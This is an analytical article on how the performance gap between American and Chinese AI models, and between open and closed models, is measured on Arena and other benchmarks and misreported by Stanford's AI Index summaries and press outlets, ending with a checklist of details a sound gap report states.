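Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Chinese models' lag might grow to as much as nine months, from three to six months previously. It bases this on the new limits on rented chips and the measures against distillation, and it cites the 18-point difference between Fable 5.2 and K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. It doesn't explain how it gets nine months from this evidence, when the lag would reach that level, or by which measure.

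Whether a nine-month gap would be a change depends on the measure. The study of 17 benchmarks already put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests in the spring of 2026, so nine months on that measure would be no change. The 18-point difference doesn't translate directly into a time lag. Artificial Analysis had recently changed the tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones.

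On Raschka's measure, the lag will reach nine months on June 1, 2027 if no better open-weight model appears, because closed models reached K3.1 Pro's score on September 1, 2026. That is shortly before Kimi K4 might arrive on the delayed schedule. Nine months would be the peak, and the average lag from the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to June 1 would be about five and a half months.

Slower releases alone would not raise the average lag to nine months. If closed models improve steadily and each open model arrives with the same lag as before, the average lag grows by only half of any increase in the time between releases. Three or four models held the open-weight lead between January and May 2026, or about one every six weeks. Doubling that interval would add about three weeks to the average lag. Each new open-weight model would also have to be further behind at release, which could happen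 if developers had to train smaller models or use slower chips.

The forecast also assumes that Chinese developers won't find other computing power and that no American company will publish a stronger open-weight model. The second assumption matters only for the open-weight lag, since an American release would not bring Chinese models closer to the frontier. It would count against the forecast if Z.ai released a version of GLM-5.5 early in 2027 that was only three or four months behind the frontier, especially if it had trained the model on Huawei chips. A decision by BIS to license most of the data centres that apply before the February deadline would also count against it.

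## How annual surveys and the press report the gap

Most people learn about the gap from news reports rather than from leaderboards and tests. The most repeated finding of 2026 is Stanford HAI's statement in the AI Index that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Reporters repeated this within days, often without naming the test, and some changed the numbers.

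### One leaderboard in March 2026

The finding is based only on Arena scores. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points. Stanford HAI expressed this lead as 2.7%, but percentages of Arena scores mean little because the scale has no true zero.

The previous edition compared the two countries on four benchmarks as well as on Arena. The 2026 edition dropped that comparison, but its charts of individual tests include enough scores to make a new one. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with over 12,000 questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.2% right and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, got 87.8%. On a test of how well models call other programs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.5% and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored 72.4%. These gaps of 3.4 and 5.1 percentage points support the idea that the countries are close, but results on harder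 tests do not. In May, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on abstract puzzles and on a private programming test.

"Effectively closed" is also a strange description of the trend. DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the best American model on Arena in February 2025, and the American lead grew almost eightfold over the next 13 months. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones grew from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026, and Stanford HAI said that gap had "reopened". The two descriptions are next to each other in the chapter's list of highlights.

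The phrase makes more sense as a comparison with May 2023, when the American lead was over 300 points, enough to win about 85% of votes. The best Chinese model on the chart then was ChatGLM-6B, a small model with about 6 billion parameters. Most of the narrowing had therefore happened by early 2025.

Stanford HAI adds that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since then. Its discussion of the two countries gives scores for only two dates, and the American model is ahead on both.

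### From Stanford's summary to the headlines

The Stanford institute's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), used stronger wording than the report. Lynch used the heading "The Lead Evaporates" and wrote that China "this year" appeared to have nearly erased any American lead, although the lead had grown in the year before March 2026. Lynch gives the 2.7% figure but attributes it to "performance rankings" without naming Arena.

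Caixin Global published *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) a day later. Readers without a subscription see only two paragraphs of the article and an AI-generated digest. The digest gives the models' scores but doesn't name the leaderboard, so these readers can't tell that the scores come from votes on chat answers.

Fortune's report was more careful and gave readers enough detail to work out what the finding means. Rogelberg (2026) took the headline, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, from Lynch's summary, but named Arena, explained that its scores measure relative performance, and gave the gap in points for both May 2023 and March 2026.

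### Mixed units and a missing benchmark

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7% from "17.5-31.6 percentage points in May 2023". The older figures are from the 2025 edition and have nothing to do with Arena. They are differences in the share of questions that the best American and Chinese models answered correctly on separate benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a web summary of that edition's chapter, lists them all:

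| Benchmark | Gap at the end of 2023 | Gap at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

The Next Web's range leaves out MMMU, which had the smallest gap in 2023 and the largest in 2024. The Next Web also dates the figures to May 2023, but they describe the end of 2023. The mistake may come from the Arena chart in the 2026 edition, which begins in May 2023.

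A like-for-like comparison would use either the two columns of the table or Arena points at both dates. Both show a large fall in the gap, so The Next Web was right that it has shrunk since 2023. But the article also calls the gap "2.7% and shrinking", although it had grown from 0.4% a year earlier, and elsewhere describes the American lead as "less than three percentage points". A lead of 2.7 percentage points would mean that Claude had correctly answered an extra 2.7% of a set of questions, but Arena doesn't score models that way.

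The same article reports that China's count of notable models doubled from 15 to 30. This is an error, because it compares the 2025 count with the first count for 2024, which didn't include the models Epoch AI added later.

Another mistake concerns how close the leading companies are. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that four companies were within 25 Arena points of each other, then listed six in the "top tier". *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary from a United Nations University centre, mistakenly put all six within 25 points.

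| Company | Best score, March 2026 | Points behind Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 |

The error makes the countries look closer than they were, because the four companies within 25 points are all American and the two that UNU added are Chinese. DeepSeek's model would win about 46% of votes against Anthropic's if it were 25 points behind, but only 39% if it were 79 points behind. The list also omits ByteDance, which had the best Chinese model, so using the list to compare the countries would give a gap of 54 points instead of 39 points.

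UNU and The Next Web also repeated two percentages from Stanford HAI's highlights, 2.7% for the lead of American models and 3.3% for the lead of closed models. The two are calculated differently, and the closed models' lead is 3.4% when calculated the same way as the American lead.

### Two editions, two gaps for February 2025

Stanford HAI's two editions give different gaps for February 2025. The United States leads China by 1.7% in the 2025 edition and by 0.4% in the 2026 edition.

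The main cause is probably style control, Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers. The 2026 edition states in its footnotes that style control was on, but the 2025 edition doesn't mention it. Readers can check this against a copy of Arena's table on Hugging Face, dated March 21, 2025, which lists scores without style control alongside ranks with it.

| Model | 2025 edition | Copy of March 21, 2025 | Rank with style control | 2026 edition |
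|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's best (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in the copy) | 1,385 | 1,382 | 7th | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,362 | 1,360 | 5th | 1,400 |
| OpenAI o1 | – | 1,351 | 4th | 1,405 |

The scores in the 2025 edition are within three points of the scores without style control. With style control, o1 moves from below DeepSeek-R1 to just above it, and Google's model drops below both. The 2026 edition implies this same order, with o1 as the leading American model.

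Arena had found similarly large effects when it introduced style control. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The setting can therefore change the gap between open and closed models as well as between countries. It was Arena's default view by late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, so people who copy scores from the site may use it without choosing to.

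Style control may not explain the whole difference. In the March copy, a January 2025 version of GPT-4o ranks second with style control, above o1, yet Stanford HAI lists o1 as the American leader for February. Arena also changed how it filters and weights votes in July 2025, and began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026. It reported that the January change barely affected the rankings, although scores could change more for models with few votes. The exact day in February could also matter, because several strong American models came out that month.

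One of them, xAI's Grok-3, had 1,404 points without style control by March 21, 44 more than DeepSeek-R1. When the 2025 edition came out in April, the 23-point lead it reported was therefore about half the lead at that time.

Stanford HAI also compared the spread of the top four companies between editions, writing that it had been 97 points in the 2025 edition and was now 25. In the March copy, the spread was already down to 44 points, so most of the convergence that appears to have taken a year had happened within weeks, mainly because xAI released a better model.

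The 2026 edition is also inconsistent about when open-weight models came closest to closed ones. In the highlights, Stanford HAI writes that the gap briefly closed in 2024, when it was 7 points, and reopened in 2025. But in February 2025 the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, which has open weights, was only 5 points behind the best US model, o1, which is closed. By Stanford HAI's figures, then, open models were closest in early 2025. The labels on its open–closed chart go straight from Llama 3.1 405B to a Qwen model of July 2025, so the underlying data may omit DeepSeek-R1.

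### "23 times less"

The Next Web's headline adds that China nearly closed the gap "despite spending 23 times less". The claim combines the Arena result with the AI Index's figures for private investment in 2025, which were $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The conclusion readers will naturally draw, that Chinese developers get similar results for a twenty-third of the money, depends on several assumptions, most of them doubtful.

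It assumes that the models are about equally good. They are close on Arena, but other tests put Chinese models several months behind.

It also assumes that private investment measures what each country spends. The ratio for large companies' capital spending is closer to 7 to 1, and the private figures leave out Chinese state funds. Lynch and The Next Web both mention the state funds, and The Next Web says the ratio "may be less dramatic than it appears". But its article ends by describing the spending gap as "23 to 1 and growing", without the caveat. Rogelberg repeats the 23-to-1 ratio without mentioning state funds.

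The money would also need to have funded the models being compared. ByteDance develops Dola-Seed inside a much larger business, so the $12.4 billion figure is almost useless for estimating what that model cost. The American figure of $285.9 billion includes money for many AI companies that do not train large models. Some of that money will pay for data centres and models that did not exist when Arena's users voted in March 2026.

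Even with the right cost figures, a small gap would not show that the extra American money was wasted. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points, a developer with 23 times as much can expect only a limited lead. The developer that is behind can also learn from published methods and from answers from the leader's models, which makes catching up cheaper than going first. Comparing efficiency would require knowing what ByteDance and Anthropic each spent on the two models, including failed experiments and salaries, but neither company publishes this.

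### How a cyber result became a general one

In July 2026, AISI put two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested only cyber tasks and warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

NDTV reported this as evidence that Chinese models were catching up with American ones faster than before, and didn't mention cybersecurity. It presented a result about one skill as a result about AI in general, and a comparison of open with closed models as a comparison of countries. The two comparisons are easy to confuse here because both open models were Chinese and the closed models they matched were American.

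NDTV also quoted a technology executive, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who said the gap was "collapsing exponentially", from 10 months to four, and would soon disappear. His figures are the top of the old range and the bottom of the new one, which makes the drop 60%. The midpoints fell from 8 months to 5.5, or about 30%. Two estimates are also too few to show that a decline is exponential, and an exponential decline would never reach zero.

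The general claim was roughly right for GLM-5.2 but not for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI, which did test overall capability, placed GLM-5.2 about six months behind. It had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, which is outside AISI's range.

Other outlets kept more of the original finding. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) has a general headline, but its first sentence limits the result to cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* specifies cyber in its headline but gives the full range only in the text, since the headline includes just the lower end.

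The headline of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* goes further than the article's text, which says that open models have "nearly caught" the frontier. The article's evidence is a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind two closed models on cyber and biology tasks.

Press reports can also change technical details. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, on CAISI's scale, 400 more points mean a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. In fact, 400 more points multiply the odds by ten, not the probability. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them with 400 more points.

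### What the AI Index says about its own limits

Readers can find most of these problems because Stanford HAI publishes its sources. Under the Arena charts in the 2026 edition, it lists the month of the data and the style-control setting. The difference between the editions would be much harder to explain without these details. Stanford HAI also states that it assumes companies' own results are accurate.

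In its list of highlights, Stanford HAI follows the statement that the gap has "effectively closed" with one on the reliability of benchmarks, where it warns that a model's place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. Later in the chapter, it describes Arena as a complement to other tests and notes that many models' confidence intervals overlap. Neither Rogelberg nor The Next Web reported the warning about Arena.

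A similar section in the 2025 edition cited a review of 24 benchmarks. Of these, 14 did not report statistical significance and 17 lacked the scripts needed to repeat the results. MMLU, one of the four tests Stanford HAI used to compare the countries that year, was among those that did poorly against quality standards.

The section on reliability may contain an error. Stanford HAI reports that up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. If it has that meaning here, reviewers found 21 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious, and the 42% doesn't apply to the whole test.

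Percentages are easy to misread out of context, even when the survey explains them. Scientific American reported from the 2025 edition that the "performance gap" between open and closed models had narrowed from 8% to 1.7%. Someone who reads only that sentence could mistake the gap for a difference in exam results.

### What a report of a gap should state

A sound report needs six details. The table gives them for the AI Index's finding about the United States and China.

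| Detail | The finding of the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview |
| Test | Votes on Arena's leaderboard for written chat, with style control |
| Unit | 39 Arena points, or about 56% of votes for Claude |
| Uncertainty | Not given with the figure; probably 7 to 14 points either way |
| Comparison | The United States with China; both models are closed |

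The uncertainty estimate assumes that each score could be off by 5 to 10 points, which is common for recent models on Arena. A 39-point lead is well outside that margin. The older gaps are less clear. With the margins in the March 2025 copy, the 23-point lead in the 2025 edition becomes 23 ± 9, which is still a real lead, but the 5-point lead in the 2026 edition becomes about 5 ± 8, which is a tie.

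Reports of rankings should include a margin of error too. Arena's *Ranking Method* explains how the company calculates a range of ranks for each model. The best rank assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its confidence interval and every other model's is at the bottom, and the worst rank assumes the reverse. Arena treats two models as tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, so a report that a model is "first" should also mention any other models that might be first.

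Reports also have to name the groups exactly. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard and gives the share of open models as 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, so a reader who saw only a percentage for "open models" could be wrong by a factor of almost five.
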